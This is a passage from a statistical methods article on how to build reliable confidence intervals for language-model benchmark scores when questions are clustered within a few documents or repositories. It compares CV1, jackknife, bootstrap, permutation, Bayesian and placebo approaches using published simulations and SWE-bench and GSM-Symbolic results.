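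Ten or twenty documents are too few to estimate α, so an evaluator can't tell from a small benchmark whether this theory applies. Benchmark creators can ensure that it doesn't by limiting the number of questions per document.

### Weighting documents equally

Another way to handle a dominant document is to average the document averages, so that each document counts equally. Chiang and colleagues propose this kind of reweighting for regressions and show that it remains valid even when α is 1, as it is for the sizes of cities. They also propose keeping the original estimate and taking critical values from many random subsets of the clusters, but this method requires α to be above 1.

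Weighting documents equally changes what the benchmark estimates. The ordinary average is the expected score on a randomly chosen question, so documents with more questions count for more. The equally weighted average is the expected score on a question from a randomly chosen document. Suppose a model scores 80% on a document with 90 questions and 40% on one with 10. The ordinary average is 76% and the equally weighted average is 60%, and each is correct for the quantity it estimates. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found lower scores when every repository had the same chance of selection.

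MacKinnon advises against mechanical reweighting. In his sample with one cluster of 10 observations, weighting clusters equally would give each of those 10 as much weight as 50 observations from another cluster, which wastes information. The problem is worse in SWE-bench Verified, where Flask's single task would count as much as Django's 231 combined. At ρ = 0.034, equal weighting would raise the true standard error of the average by about 22% and leave G* at 4.0, with Flask contributing 43% of the variance. Without Flask and seaborn, the two repositories with fewer than eight tasks, G* would be 8.4 and the standard error would be lower than for the ordinary average, but the claim would then be about repositories large enough to supply a reasonable number of tasks.

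The purpose of the evaluation should determine the weights. A developer who will use a model on one codebase cares about the typical repository, so equal weights suit this purpose. If an evaluator has no preference, it helps to calculate both averages. A large gap between them means that performance depends on document size, which a single score would not show.

### Comparisons within and between documents

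When two models answer the same questions, the comparison reduces to one paired difference per document, as in the earlier examples. This pairing isn't possible when an evaluator wants to know whether a model does worse on scanned documents than on digital ones, because each document belongs to only one group. If the claim is about open and closed models in general, each model is also in only one group. The models are then the clusters, and each model's average over the shared documents is a single observation. Economists call one group "treated" and the other "controls", even if nobody assigned a treatment.

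With G₁ scanned documents and G₀ digital ones, and document averages that have variance τ² in both groups, the variance of the difference between the group averages is

τ² × (1/G₁ + 1/G₀)

The smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. If document scores have a standard deviation of 18 points within each group, the difference between the means of two scanned and eight digital documents has a standard error of 14.2 points. Adding an unlimited number of digital documents would only reduce it to 12.7 points, while using five documents of each kind would reduce it to 11.4.

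Partial leverage shows the same imbalance. If all documents have the same number of questions, each scanned document has a partial leverage of G₀/(G × G₁) and each digital one has G₁/(G × G₀). In the example, the two scanned documents have 40% each and the eight digital ones share the remaining 20%, so G* is 3.1. Adding digital documents lowers G*, which is 2.0 when there are 198 of them. As the larger group grows, G* approaches the number of documents in the smaller group.

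The same limit applies when an evaluator asks whether one model's lead over another is smaller on scans. The lead on each document is a paired difference, so it varies less than the scores do, but the evaluator is still comparing two scanned documents with eight digital ones. Where possible, it is better to present the same documents in both forms. Each document then yields one difference between its digital and scanned versions, and the methods for paired differences apply.

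### Why CV1 is far too small

For a comparison between groups, V₀ adds up two sums of squares, one around each group's own average:

V₀ = Σ_scanned (ȳ_g − ȳ₁)²/G₁² + Σ_digital (ȳ_g − ȳ₀)²/G₀²

Here ȳ₁ and ȳ₀ are the group averages. As with a single average, the expected value of the scanned part is (G₁ − 1)/G₁ times what it should be. With two scanned documents, it is half the correct value. With one, the scanned part is exactly zero, because a lone document never differs from its own average. CV1 multiplies the total by G/(G − 1), which corrects for the overall number of documents but barely corrects for a small group within it.

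As a result, adding digital documents makes CV1 worse. With two scanned documents, its expected value is 64% of the true variance when there are eight digital documents and 51% when there are 198. With one scanned document and nine digital ones, it is 10%.

The estimate is also unstable, because if the two scanned documents happen to have similar scores, their part of the estimate is almost zero. We can calculate the coverage exactly for two scanned documents, a very large number of digital ones, and normally distributed document averages. An interval based on CV1 then contains the true difference 60% of the time, even though the number of clusters looks ample and t(G − 1) is practically the normal distribution.

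Simulations in Hansen's *Standard Errors for Difference-in-Difference Regression* support this. In them, a few clusters receive a treatment between two periods, and the regression compares the change in those clusters with the change in the others. The change in a cluster therefore corresponds to a document's average score. The treatment effect varied little between individuals in one set of simulations and a lot in the other, where the treated clusters were therefore much more variable than the controls. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, in per cent.

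| Clusters | Treated | CV1, similar effects | Restricted bootstrap, similar effects | Adjusted jackknife, similar effects | CV1, varied effects | Restricted bootstrap, varied effects | Adjusted jackknife, varied effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 93 | 93 | 95 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| 10 | 2 | 85 | 96 | 99 | 70 | 69 | 94 |
| 200 | 4 | 83 | 94 | 95 | 83 | 89 | 95 |
| 200 | 3 | 78 | 100 | 96 | 76 | 84 | 95 |
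| 200 | 2 | 64 | 100 | 98 | 61 | 93 | 95 |
| 200 | 1 | 14 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 99 | 100 |

Unequal cluster sizes lowered coverage further. When one of two treated clusters had 19 observations and the other had one, the coverage of CV1 intervals fell as low as 36%.

### Why the restricted bootstrap rejects too rarely

MacKinnon and Webb warn that the restricted wild bootstrap, otherwise the best version, can reject far too rarely when very few clusters are treated. It assumes that the groups have the same average, so it calculates residuals around the overall average. If the great majority of documents are digital, the overall average is close to the digital average, and the residuals of the scanned documents contain nearly the whole observed gap.

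Suppose there are three scanned documents, all with low scores. In a quarter of the bootstrap samples, they all receive the same random sign. The gap in those samples is therefore about as large as the real one, in either direction, and the standard error is similar. Random signs on the digital documents make t* slightly larger than t in nearly half of these samples and slightly smaller in the rest. The smallest possible P value is therefore around 0.125, however large the true gap. It is around 0.25 with two scanned documents and around 0.5 with one. This explains why intervals had 100% coverage in Hansen's simulations with 200 clusters and up to three treated ones, and it means that the corresponding test can't detect a difference of any size.

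If the scanned documents are much more variable than the digital ones, the bootstrap can instead give a P value that is too small. The overall average lies slightly closer to the scanned documents than the digital average does, so the simulated gap is a little smaller than the real one. Noise from the digital documents is normally large enough to outweigh this difference. When the digital documents vary little by comparison, t* almost never exceeds t in the samples where the signs agree. With ten clusters, two of them treated, and varied effects, the bootstrap interval covered the true value 69% of the time.

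MacKinnon finds such simulations hard to justify for tests of no effect, because the treatment would have to change the variance of the outcome without changing its mean. That objection is weaker for confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference whether or not it is zero. Scans could also easily range from clear to barely legible, which would make scores on scanned documents more variable. MacKinnon suggests checking for unequal variance by regressing the squared residuals on an indicator for the treated group, but two scanned documents are too few for that check to be informative.

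He also analyses a real experiment in which 4 of 12 economics classes met female role models, and the outcome was whether students took another economics course. The CV1 standard error was 5.2 percentage points, smaller than the 6.7 from a formula that ignores clustering, which he takes as a sign that CV1 is biased downwards. Because only four classes were treated, the methods gave different P values: 0.021 with CV1, 0.055 with CV3, 0.040 with the score-adjusted restricted bootstrap and 0.10 with a bootstrap that resampled whole classes.

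### What the adjusted jackknife costs

Hansen recommends combining his cautious version of the jackknife with adjusted degrees of freedom K and a scale factor a. For a comparison of groups of equal-sized documents, leaving out one of G₁ scanned documents shifts the difference by that document's deviation from the scanned average, divided by G₁ − 1. The squared standard error is therefore

Σ_scanned (ȳ_g − ȳ₁)²/(G₁ − 1)² + Σ_digital (ȳ_g − ȳ₀)²/(G₀ − 1)²

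For two scanned and eight digital documents, K is 1.3 and a is 1.35. The interval extends 5.5 standard errors on either side, compared with 2.26 for t(9).

Suppose a model scores 45% and 55% on two scanned documents, and 90, 85, 80, 75, 75, 70, 65 and 60% on eight digital ones. The group averages are 50% and 75%, a gap of 25 points.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | P value |
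|---|---|---|---|
| CV1 with t(9) | 5.1 | 13 to 37 | 0.001 |
| Two-sample t test, equal variances | 7.7 | 7 to 43 | 0.011 |
| Adjusted jackknife | 8.0 | −19 to 69 | 0.10 |

The classical two-sample t test pools the variation in the two groups. It is exact if document averages are normally distributed and equally variable in both groups, and most of its information about the variance comes from the digital documents. The adjusted jackknife estimates the scanned documents' variance separately, from the single difference between 45% and 55%. Most of the extra width comes from dropping the assumption of equal variances.

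In Hansen's simulations with two to four treated clusters, the adjusted jackknife had coverage of at least 91% in every design, including those with skewed errors, binary outcomes and very unequal clusters. The results were not very sensitive to the assumption behind K and a that errors are independent and normal with equal variance. With one treated cluster, the standard error is about as large as the estimate, so the t statistic is always close to 1. Hansen describes the resulting interval as uninformative but not misleading.

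Hansen also applied the method to a regression on birth control use with 6,929 women in 47 states. Two of the states were early to repeal their bans on sales. With CV1, early repeal seemed to reduce birth control use (t = −4.2). With the jackknife, the standard error was more than five times as large, and the P value rose from below 0.001 to 0.18. K was 1.02, a clear sign that the result depended on very few clusters.

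### Reassigning the labels

A permutation test avoids standard errors by asking how unusual the observed split is. Hagemann (2017), in *Placebo Inference on Treatment Effects When the Number of Clusters Is Small*, develops one for clusters:

1. Estimate the quantity of interest separately in each cluster. For a benchmark, this is the average score on each document.
2. Subtract the average of the control clusters from the average of the treated ones.
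3. Repeat the calculation for every other way of choosing the same number of "treated" clusters.
4. If the groups differ in size, multiply each of these placebo differences by the standard error of the real split and divide it by that of the placebo split.
5. The one-sided P value is the share of splits, including the real one, with a difference at least as large as the real one. Doubling the smaller of the two one-sided values gives a two-sided P value.

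In the example, there are 45 ways to label two of the ten documents as scanned. The real labels produce the most negative difference of the 45, with or without the adjustment in step 4, so the one-sided P value is 1/45 = 0.022. The two-sided P value is 0.044.

Hagemann reports that the test performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters and has more power than several alternatives at that size, but this refers to one-sided tests. Six documents can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest one-sided P value is 0.05 and the smallest two-sided one is 0.10. With four documents in each group, there are 70 splits and the two-sided P value can be as low as 0.029.

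The general proof lets the number of clusters grow, even if slowly. With a fixed number, the clusters must be very similar. The proof also requires every cluster in a group to estimate the same underlying value, with errors that shrink as clusters get larger, which isn't true of documents that differ in difficulty. Benchmarks often allow a simpler justification. If the null hypothesis is that scanned and digital documents have the same distribution of average scores, and the documents are independent draws, every labelling is equally likely. The unadjusted test is then valid for any number of documents, whether or not their scores are normal.

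That argument fails if the groups have equal means but different variances. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters*, allows each cluster to have its own variance but assumes normally distributed estimates. The test uses the same reassignments with a stricter threshold. For example, a one-sided test at the 5% level with five clusters in each group rejects only if the ordinary permutation P value is at most 0.0158. Without the assumption of similar variances, the test also needs more clusters. At the 5% level, a one-sided test needs at least five in each group and a two-sided test needs six, so this version can't be used for two scanned documents.

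### A single document in one group

If there is only one scanned document, the data contain no information about how much scanned documents vary. Any test has to bring in an assumption about this. Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, make that assumption explicit. Let s be the standard deviation of the average scores on G₀ digital documents. The evaluator divides the gap between the scanned document and the digital average by s and compares the result with

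t* × √(h² + 1/G₀)

where t* is the usual two-sided critical value from t(G₀ − 1). The number h is the evaluator's upper limit on how variable a scanned document's score can be, relative to each digital document's. For h = 1, the scanned document can be no more variable than any of the digital ones. The method assumes normal document averages, and the formula covers many common combinations of significance level and number of clusters. Other cases require a numerical search.

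With six digital documents, t* is 2.57, so the gap has to exceed 2.8 standard deviations for h = 1 and 5.2 for h = 2. If the digital scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, these thresholds are 28 and 52 points.

The evaluator can report the largest h for which the result remains significant, rather than choose a single value. For a gap of 40 points, this largest h is 1.5, so readers can accept the result if they believe that scores on scanned documents are at most 1.5 times as variable. Lau and Li recommend this approach when there is no good basis for choosing h. Their test works with as few as two control clusters. Hagemann's earlier test needs at least 14 for two-sided testing at the 5% level if the treated cluster can be twice as variable as all but one of the controls.

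A significant result still doesn't show that scanning caused the gap. The one scanned document may also be the only one about tax law or with large tables, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding a second scanned document on another subject, or a digital copy of the first, would help more than refining the critical value.

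## Measured coverage on language-model benchmarks

Most of the coverage figures so far come from theory or from simulations designed for economics. To measure an interval's coverage on a language-model benchmark, researchers need a true score, which they can get in two ways. They can treat a large benchmark as the whole population, use the score on the full set as the truth, and draw many small benchmarks from it. This keeps the irregular shape of real scores. They can also choose a distribution of document accuracies and simulate right and wrong answers from it. This allows any number of documents, but the results depend on the chosen distribution.

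### Small benchmarks drawn from large ones

Qiu drew small benchmarks from GSM-Symbolic. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, first attempted 20 variants of each of the 250 templates, 64 times each. Qiu then drew 1,000 benchmarks of 100 problems for each number of templates: 100, 50, 20 or 10. Every benchmark had the same mix of difficulty levels. The score was pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt.

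| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, naive interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, because its formula uses only the number of problems and the spread of their scores. With 100 templates it was too wide, because each draw included much of the pool. With ten templates it excluded the true score about half the time.

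The cluster bootstrap, which here resamples whole templates, did much better, but its coverage still fell to 85% with ten templates. Small-sample theory explains this shortfall well. Keeping the difficulty mix fixed meant splitting the ten templates into groups of four, three and three. If the bootstrap resamples within those groups, it underestimates the variance by about 30% on average, and the estimate has only seven degrees of freedom. If template averages are also normally distributed, with the same variance at each difficulty level, coverage should be about 86%. The same calculation gives about 92% for 20 templates, where Qiu measured 93%.

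Qiu also drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, using the published results of 129 systems. Each system's score on all 500 tasks was treated as the true value. The last column of the table below gives the theoretical coverage of V₀ with a multiplier of 1.96, for equal clusters with normally distributed averages.

| Design | Coverage, cluster bootstrap | Theoretical coverage |
|---|---|---|
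| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 91% | 89% |
| 4 repositories, 10 each | 82% | 81% |
| 2 repositories, 20 each | 53% | 60% |
| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0% | 0% |

The agreement is closer than one might expect, given that the theory leaves out two features of these draws. Choosing repositories with equal probability lowers the average score, which reduces coverage. Drawing a large share of the eligible repositories, such as eight out of ten, makes scores more stable, which increases coverage.

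With two repositories, a resample can contain both of them or either one twice, so the average can take only three values. A percentile interval runs from one repository's score to the other's, and it contains the true score only if one repository scores above it and the other below. For a symmetric distribution, that happens half the time. With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width.

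Naive intervals had 83% coverage in that last design, better than the cluster bootstrap. Tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated, so ignoring the correlation hurt coverage less than trying to estimate it from a single repository.

### Adjusting the interval for a proportion

The closest thing to a direct test of a degrees-of-freedom correction comes from research on text classification. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Kylie Anglin simulated a classifier that labels texts written by different people, who correspond to the documents in a benchmark. The classifier's accuracy varied across people, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so ρ was about 0.11. Anglin drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of 3 or 30 texts each.

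The most accurate formula in these simulations works in three steps:

1. Estimate ρ from the data and divide the number of questions by the design effect to get an effective sample size.
2. Multiply that number by (1.96/t*)², where t* is the critical value from t(G − 1).
3. Treat the result as a number of independent questions, add two correct and two wrong answers, and calculate the usual interval for a proportion. This last step is known as the Agresti–Coull interval.

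Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly, with 25 questions on each of eight documents and an estimated ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 59. With seven degrees of freedom, t* is 2.36, which reduces the effective sample size to 40. The interval runs from 76% to 96% with the four added answers and would run from 81% to 99% without them. The added answers move the interval towards 50%, which helps because when intervals for high scores miss the true score, they are usually too high.

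With about 30 texts per person, unadjusted Agresti–Coull intervals covered the true accuracy about 65% of the time. For 20 people, using the effective sample size alone gave 93.0% coverage, and adding the correction for degrees of freedom gave 94.7%. Resampling whole people gave less than 90% coverage with fewer than 20 people. The corrected interval was approximately accurate throughout, though wider than the alternatives with fewer than ten people. Anglin tested only one average accuracy and one value of ρ with clustered texts.

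A hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then resamples texts within each person, also reached 94.7% coverage for 20 people. Anglin had added one imaginary person to the data, with one correct and one wrong answer, to stop the interval from collapsing at high accuracies. With the same addition, a bootstrap that resampled whole people reached only 91.7%.

The hierarchical version is probably accurate because two errors cancel out. Each person's average already contains the noise from individual texts, and resampling those texts adds that noise a second time. With 30 texts per person and a ρ of 0.11, this inflates the variance by about 20%, which almost exactly makes up for the ordinary cluster bootstrap's underestimate with 20 people. With three texts per person, the inflation is nearly 50%, and Anglin found coverage consistently above 95%. On GSM-Symbolic, with ten variants per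 template and a ρ of 0.74, the inflation would be only 3%, so the method would hardly improve on resampling whole templates.

### Borrowing ρ from other results

All of these corrections need at least two documents. Suppose a model solves 40% of 40 tasks from one repository. Its true average across repositories could be 40% if this one is typical, or 55% if this one is unusually hard. The 40 results look the same in both cases, because whatever the tasks have in common shifts their average without affecting the scatter around it.

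The missing information has to come from outside the evaluation. Qiu estimates ρ from a pilot study or from earlier results and widens the naive interval accordingly. With m problems per source, the interval is

s̄ ± 1.96 × (naive standard error) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot gave a ρ of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the widening factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8. This raises the naive standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.2.

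Qiu tested the widened intervals on data not used to estimate ρ. For designs with several problems per source, their coverage was 93 to 98% for pass@1 on GSM-Symbolic and 94 to 95% on SWE-bench Verified, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

The formula uses 1.96 instead of a t multiplier because the standard error no longer depends on the few sources in the evaluation. With two sources, the multiplier from t(1) is 12.7, so a t interval would on average be about five times as wide as an interval based on a known ρ. With ten sources, the t interval would be only slightly wider. An outside estimate of ρ is therefore most valuable for the smallest benchmarks, where the evaluator is also least likely to notice if the estimate is wrong.

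The method failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. Qiu suggests that the pilot was too small to estimate ρ, or that the simple widening factor leaves out features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, and Qiu advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

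### How large a pilot has to be

The GSM-Symbolic pilot used 15 of the 100 original maths questions, which gave 40 templates. Qiu repeated the analysis with smaller and larger pilots. The table below shows how far the predicted increase in the standard deviation was from the measured increase, for 100 problems from ten templates. The prediction accounted for the sampling plan. The range covers the middle 90% of results from 20 random splits of the questions.

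| Questions in the pilot | Median error | Range of errors | Coverage, pass@1 | Coverage, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6% | −38 to +20% | 90% | 61% |
| 9 | −5% | −26 to +11% | 91% | 75% |
| 15 | −2% | −11 to +16% | 93% | 76% |
| 24 | +4% | −12 to +13% | 93% | 82% |

For pass@1, six questions gave reasonable coverage on average, but the estimate from a single pilot of that size could be badly wrong. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources with several problems from each. An evaluator with only ten documents has too few to follow this advice, so the estimate must come from other documents.

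A pilot can take more model calls than the evaluation it supports. The pilot with 15 questions took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for an evaluation with 100 problems and 16 attempts at each. Such a pilot makes sense only if the evaluator reuses ρ, for example to test many versions of a model during training.

On SWE-bench Verified, the pilot required no new runs because other developers had already published their results. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the results of three earlier systems predicted the typical increase in the standard deviation with a median error of 1%, and coverage was 94%. Using 20 earlier systems instead of three narrowed the range of errors but did not change coverage.

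### When ρ doesn't transfer

Qiu tested two kinds of transfer, applying ρ to new questions answered by the same model on GSM-Symbolic, and to new systems attempting the same 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Neither test covers a new model on new documents, which is what an evaluator faces when a benchmark has no earlier results.

Even on SWE-bench Verified, the prediction describes a typical system, not every system. The median pilot estimate of ρ was 0.037, but some systems had values around 0.07. With 20 tasks per repository, an interval based on 0.037 would be about 16% too narrow for a system whose ρ is 0.073. Its coverage would fall modestly, to about 90%, if the average were unbiased and normally distributed. Coverage can fall further when ρ is larger. If an evaluator borrowed a ρ of 0.3 for ten templates with ten variants each, and the correct value was 0.74, coverage would be about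 83%.

Qiu suggests that teams plan with a borrowed value of ρ and then estimate their own once they have results. In a check on the SWE-bench systems with two repositories, each system's own ρ predicted the increase in its standard deviation with a median error of 2%. But Qiu calculated each ρ from the system's results on all 12 repositories. A team that has run only two can't do this, so it should show how its interval changes over a plausible range of ρ.

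### Planning for a standard error of 4 points

An estimate of ρ can also help an evaluator choose sources before an evaluation. In Qiu's example, a team can afford 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and wants the standard deviation of a model's score to be at most 4 points, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±8 points. The standard deviations predicted from the pilot are 2.6 points for 100 templates, 3.9 for 50, 6.4 for 20 and 9.1 for ten. The team can therefore use 50 templates with two problems each. The measured standard deviation for that design was also 3.9 points.

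If only 20 templates were available, writing more problems per template would not reduce the standard deviation much. Going from five problems per template to ten would lower it by about 2%, and even an unlimited number would lower it only from 6.4 to about 6.2 points.

The 4-point target refers to the average score on the existing pool of templates. For a claim about new templates, the finite-population corrections no longer apply, and the standard error for 50 templates is about 3.4 × √(1 + 0.74) = 4.5 points, which is above the target. To meet it, the team would need about 63 templates with two problems each or about 73 with one. These figures assume that new templates vary as much as the existing ones.

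For SWE-bench Verified, where the claim was again about the existing 500 tasks, using few repositories reduced precision less. The score's standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so the 40 concentrated tasks gave about the same precision as 26 random ones. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than drawing 40 at random. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so every such draw included most of those ten, and the repository mix varied less than in a random draw. Adjusting the score for the difficulty of the selected tasks reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design. An evaluator with results from earlier systems can make this adjustment without running more tasks.

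### Bayesian intervals and their priors

A Bayesian model brings in outside information in a different way. Instead of using one value for ρ, it starts with a probability distribution over possible values, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such a model in simulations of small benchmarks. They chose the model's overall accuracy θ at random between 0 and 1, then gave each document its own accuracy from a beta distribution:

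θ_g ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The document accuracies have mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), so ρ is 1/(d + 1). The number d controls how similar the documents are, and Bowyer and colleagues drew it from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution.

The simulations covered benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions in total, using 100 values of θ and 200 datasets for each value and size. Neither the naive intervals nor the clustered ones based on the normal distribution reached their stated coverage on small benchmarks. The Bayesian interval reached its stated coverage at every size.

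The simulated data came from the same statistical model and priors that the Bayesian interval assumes. Under those conditions, a 95% Bayesian interval by definition contains the true value in exactly 95% of simulations on average, however few documents there are. This success therefore confirms that the computation works, but not that the statistical model suits real benchmarks.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where the assumptions were partly wrong. They generated θ from distributions concentrated near 50%, 83% or 17%, or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%, but still computed the interval as if every accuracy were equally likely. Coverage of the clustered Bayesian interval remained close to ideal. However, they always drew d from the same distribution they used to compute the interval, so they did not test the effect of a wrong prior for ρ.

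That prior favors high values of ρ, with a median of 0.59 and only a 5% chance of a value below 0.25. The chance of a ρ below 0.1 is about 1 in 8,000, although such values are common on real benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the simulated benchmarks, d is below 1, which makes the distribution of document accuracies U-shaped, with most documents close to 0 or 100%. Clustered intervals perform especially poorly on such scores. Anglin's simulations used a ρ of 0.11, which corresponds to a d of 8. Under the prior, the chance of a d of 8 or higher is about 0.03%.

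This prior would have little effect with hundreds of documents, but it still matters with ten. For example, ten documents with about 200 questions each might have an average accuracy of 63% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points between document averages, similar to the LoCoMo results in the first section. The t interval would run from about 59% to 67%. A rough calculation with Bowyer and colleagues' model and priors gives an interval from 47% to 72%, about three times as wide. The document averages are very similar, but the prior gives such similarity so little probability that the model attributes much of it to chance.

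In this example, the prior makes the interval too wide. A prior that favoured small values of ρ could make it too narrow on a benchmark like GSM-Symbolic. The evaluator could instead base the prior on ρ from comparable benchmarks, which amounts to Qiu's approach with an allowance for uncertainty about ρ. Reporting the interval for two or three priors would also help. If the intervals differ greatly, the documents alone don't determine how wide the error bar should be.

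The UK AI Security Institute has developed software for fitting models of this kind. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* as a general framework for evaluations with nested data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* uses the software to compare hierarchical Bayesian regressions with the cluster bootstrap. On a benchmark for AI agents, the Bayesian regressions' estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to changes in the available data. Greater stability doesn't imply better coverage, because a prior that pulls every estimate towards the same value makes results more stable even if that value is wrong.

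NIST compared a related type of regression, the generalized linear mixed model, with simpler methods that don't use regression. On real and simulated benchmark data, both approaches gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The regressions estimated uncertainty more efficiently when their assumptions were correct. NIST notes that the regressions need more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data. With few documents, the assumption about how documents vary is hard to check.

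### Benchmarks for agents

Evaluations of AI agents often have several levels of nesting, and coverage depends heavily on which of them an interval takes into account. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, introduced DigiWorld, a benchmark with 387 types of task in 15 mobile apps. Each type of task, or scenario, can appear in many configurations with different data, visual themes and starting screens, and the agent can attempt each configuration several times. In simulations based on real DigiWorld results, they measured the coverage of three bootstrap intervals for the overall score:

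| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The last version works well partly because there are about 26 scenarios per app, so it doesn't have to estimate the variation between scenarios from only a few. But it never resamples the apps, which D'Oro and colleagues treat as a fixed, curated set of 15. The 95% coverage therefore applies to claims about new tasks in these apps. An interval for claims about other apps would be based on only 15 clusters and would need to be wider. It could be much wider, since D'Oro and colleagues note that differences between apps account for most of the uncertainty.

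*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how agents' success depends on the time a task takes a human. It resamples whole families of related tasks 1,000 times and reports percentile intervals. In the more recent of METR's two data releases, the main analysis for each model includes between 63 and 79 families, which should be enough for this method if no family dominates. In the older release, the number ranges from 5 to 49. With five equally important families and normally distributed family averages, such an interval would have about 85% coverage.

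Each task gets a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task. This is a compromise between weighting tasks equally, which would make the larger family count 16 times as much, and weighting families equally.

### Methods without a direct test

None of these studies measured the coverage of the plain t(G − 1) interval or the wild cluster bootstrap on clustered benchmark questions. Qiu mentions CV2 and the wild cluster bootstrap as improvements for small numbers of clusters but tests neither. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) simulated user ratings of language models with some ratings missing. Only cluster-robust intervals reached 95% coverage. Their theory requires the number of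 clusters to grow without limit, and they too mention the wild cluster bootstrap only as an alternative.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) stress-tests the leaderboards of five versions of SWE-bench using the wild cluster bootstrap, with repositories as clusters. On SWE-bench Verified, the three leading models came first in 31%, 29% and 34% of the simulated rankings, so the test could hardly separate them. The analysis doesn't measure how often such rankings are right. One result rests on three clusters, and the paper treats it only as a sensitivity check.

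Bowyer and colleagues tried a t interval, but only for comparing two models on independent questions. It had better coverage than the normal interval, but they dismissed it because it was more than 100 points wide on the smallest benchmarks. The difference between two accuracies can be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so an interval of that width still rules out some values. With three questions per model, a very wide interval is also a fair description of the evaluator's uncertainty.

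The case for the t interval on benchmarks is therefore indirect. The theory behind it predicted most of the cluster bootstrap's shortfall in coverage in Qiu's experiments. In the design with ten templates, correcting the variance within each difficulty level and using the multiplier for seven degrees of freedom, 2.36, should bring coverage close to 95%. Qiu's published data and code would make this easy to check.

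There is the least evidence on coverage for the difference between two models' scores on the same documents. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons, but with independent questions. Qiu, Anglin, and D'Oro and colleagues measured coverage in their experiments for one system's score at a time. Paired differences are often more symmetric than scores, so the t interval and the sign-flip test should work better for them, but nobody has measured this on a benchmark with few documents.

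## How to run a placebo test of an error bar

A placebo test lets an evaluator check an error bar on the benchmark at hand, even if nobody has measured its coverage on similar benchmarks. The evaluator creates many versions of a comparison in which the true effect is zero, runs the planned analysis on each, and counts how often the result is significant. If a test at the 5% level gives a significant result in 15% of the versions, its error bar is too narrow. Most placebo tests need no new model answers, so thousands of repetitions take little computing time.

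### Fictitious laws and real wages

The best-known placebo test comes from labour economics. Economists often estimate the effect of a law by comparing how an outcome changed in the states that passed it with how it changed elsewhere. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested the error bars of such estimates using the weekly earnings of about 540,000 American women between 1979 and 1999. They picked 25 states and a year between 1985 and 1995 at random, and pretended those states had passed a law that year. They estimated the law's "effect" on earnings with a standard regression, and repeated this with at least 200 random laws.

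The regression showed a significant effect for 67.5% of the laws, although none of them existed. Allowing for correlation between women in the same state and year lowered the rate only to 44%. Most of the remaining error arose because a state's wages stay high or low for years at a time, so 21 yearly averages from one state carry much less information than 21 independent numbers. The state is the cluster, and its years correspond to the questions about one document.

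Bertrand and colleagues then tried several remedies on samples with fewer states. The table shows the percentage of fictitious laws for which each method found an effect.

| Method | 50 states | 20 states | 10 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly state averages treated as independent | 49 | 39 | 44 | 38 |
| Standard errors clustered by state | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Bootstrap that resamples whole states | 7 | 13 | 23 | 44 |
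| One average before and one after the law | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The method in the last row reduces each state to a single change and adjusts the critical value for the number of states. It closely resembles the t interval on document averages, and it was the most reliable method with few clusters. But it had little power. When Bertrand and colleagues added a real 2% wage increase to the data, this method detected it in 16% of samples with 50 states and 6.5% of samples with ten.

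The result depended heavily on how they constructed the fictitious laws. When they switched each law on in ten random years instead of leaving it in force from its start date, they rejected the null hypothesis in only 5% of cases, even with the standard errors that had failed so badly. This happened because a label that changes at random from year to year doesn't line up with slow movements in wages. An evaluator who assigns a fictitious property to single questions instead of whole documents would miss correlation within documents for the same reason.

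### Keeping the scores or keeping the design

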